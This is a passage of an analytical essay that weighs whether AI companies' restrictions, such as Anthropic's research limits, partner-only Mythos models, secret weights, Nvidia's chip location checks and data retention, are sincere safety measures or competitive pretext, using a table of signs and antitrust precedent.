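How strongly a sign points to pretext depends on how often sincere gatekeepers show it too. Suppose 80% of gatekeepers with a pretext exempt themselves from their own rule, and 40% of sincere ones do. A reviewer who began with even odds and then saw such an exemption should put the chance of pretext at two in three. A second sign of the same strength would raise it to four in five, but only if the two signs were independent. Often they aren't, because a single decision can both exempt the company and disadvantage its rivals.

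### The signs applied to five AI measures

As of early December 2026, the table covers Anthropic's limits on AI research help, its Mythos models for chosen partners, the secret weights of leading closed developers, Nvidia's location checks, and Anthropic's 30-day retention of customers' data. "Known" means public evidence answers the question, "disputed" means informed people read the evidence differently, and "unknown" means outsiders lack the evidence.

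| Sign | Limits on AI research help | Partner-only models | Secret weights | Chip location checks | 30-day retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the rule bind its maker? | Known: no | Known: no | Known: no | Unknown | Unknown |
| Does it treat rivals alike? | Known: yes | Disputed | Known: mostly | Unknown | Unknown |
| Has its maker published evidence? | Disputed | Known: yes | Disputed | Known: little | Disputed |
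| Does the timing fit the danger? | Known: yes | Known: yes | Disputed | Disputed | Known: yes |
| Does its maker accept outside tests? | Unknown | Known: partly | Known: partly | Unknown | Unknown |
| Does it have an end date? | Unknown | Known: no | Known: no | Unknown | Known: partly |
| Does the scope match the danger? | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed |

The three rules from which developers exempt themselves deserve different readings. Somebody has to hold a secret model's weights, so the developer's own access isn't evidence for or against its sincerity. Anthropic's use of Mythos before its partners had it is also unremarkable, since the company had to test the model. The research limits are harder to defend, because Anthropic's own research with Claude adds to the pace of progress that worried the company. Anthropic can reply that it takes better precautions than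 others would.

Nvidia's column contains the least information. The company announced its checks as Congress moved towards compulsory tracking, which could mean either that it had accepted the case for tracking or that it hoped to shape the rules.

The question about scope is disputed for every measure, and it is the one closest to the comparison of alternatives. There the evidence is somewhat better:

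- The limits on AI research help have the weakest case of the five. Developers can turn to rival models, so $G$ is probably small, and vetting would be a milder measure.
- Reserving Mythos for partners had no ready alternative in April, but the written criteria of October made the original invitation list hard to defend. A restriction can be justified in spring and excessive by autumn without any change in its maker's motives.
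- The months that secret weights buy are worth only as much as defenders make of them, so $G$ depends partly on people outside the company.
- Location checks have a low $C$ by themselves. Nvidia's demand for customer lists raises it considerably, and unannounced inspections by a public body might serve as well.
- Compulsory storage of customers' data loses the comparison if the milder designs from Anthropic and OpenAI catch as many attackers, which is least certain when the customer is the attacker.

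### When nobody can settle the motive

Even good evidence often can't settle what a company's motive was. Thousands of pages of Facebook's emails still leave room for argument about how much privacy influenced its decision to cut off access to friends' data. The heading "competitive use safeguards" in Anthropic's system card might reveal the purpose of its research limits or just be loose wording. People within a company can also have different motives. An engineer may propose a restriction out of fear, a sales manager may support it for the revenue, and the chief executive who approves it may not know which argument was decisive.

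American judges settled long ago that motive should not decide such cases. In a 1918 ruling on the Chicago grain exchange, Justice Brandeis wrote that good intentions would not save a harmful restraint, but that knowing a company's intentions could help a court interpret the facts and predict the consequences. Motive matters most for prediction. A gatekeeper that has already used safety as an excuse will probably do it again wherever a rule leaves it discretion, which is a reason to narrow the rule or let someone else make the decisions. Motive also matters for punishment, as when Apple's warning screens contributed to a finding of contempt.

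A reviewer who only has to decide whether a restriction should continue doesn't need to know the motive behind it. For Anthropic's research limits, the reviewer would need to know how many harmless projects they blocked, how much dangerous work they prevented that other models would not have helped with, and whether vetting would have prevented as much. The reviewer could find this out from test requests, error rates and a trial period.
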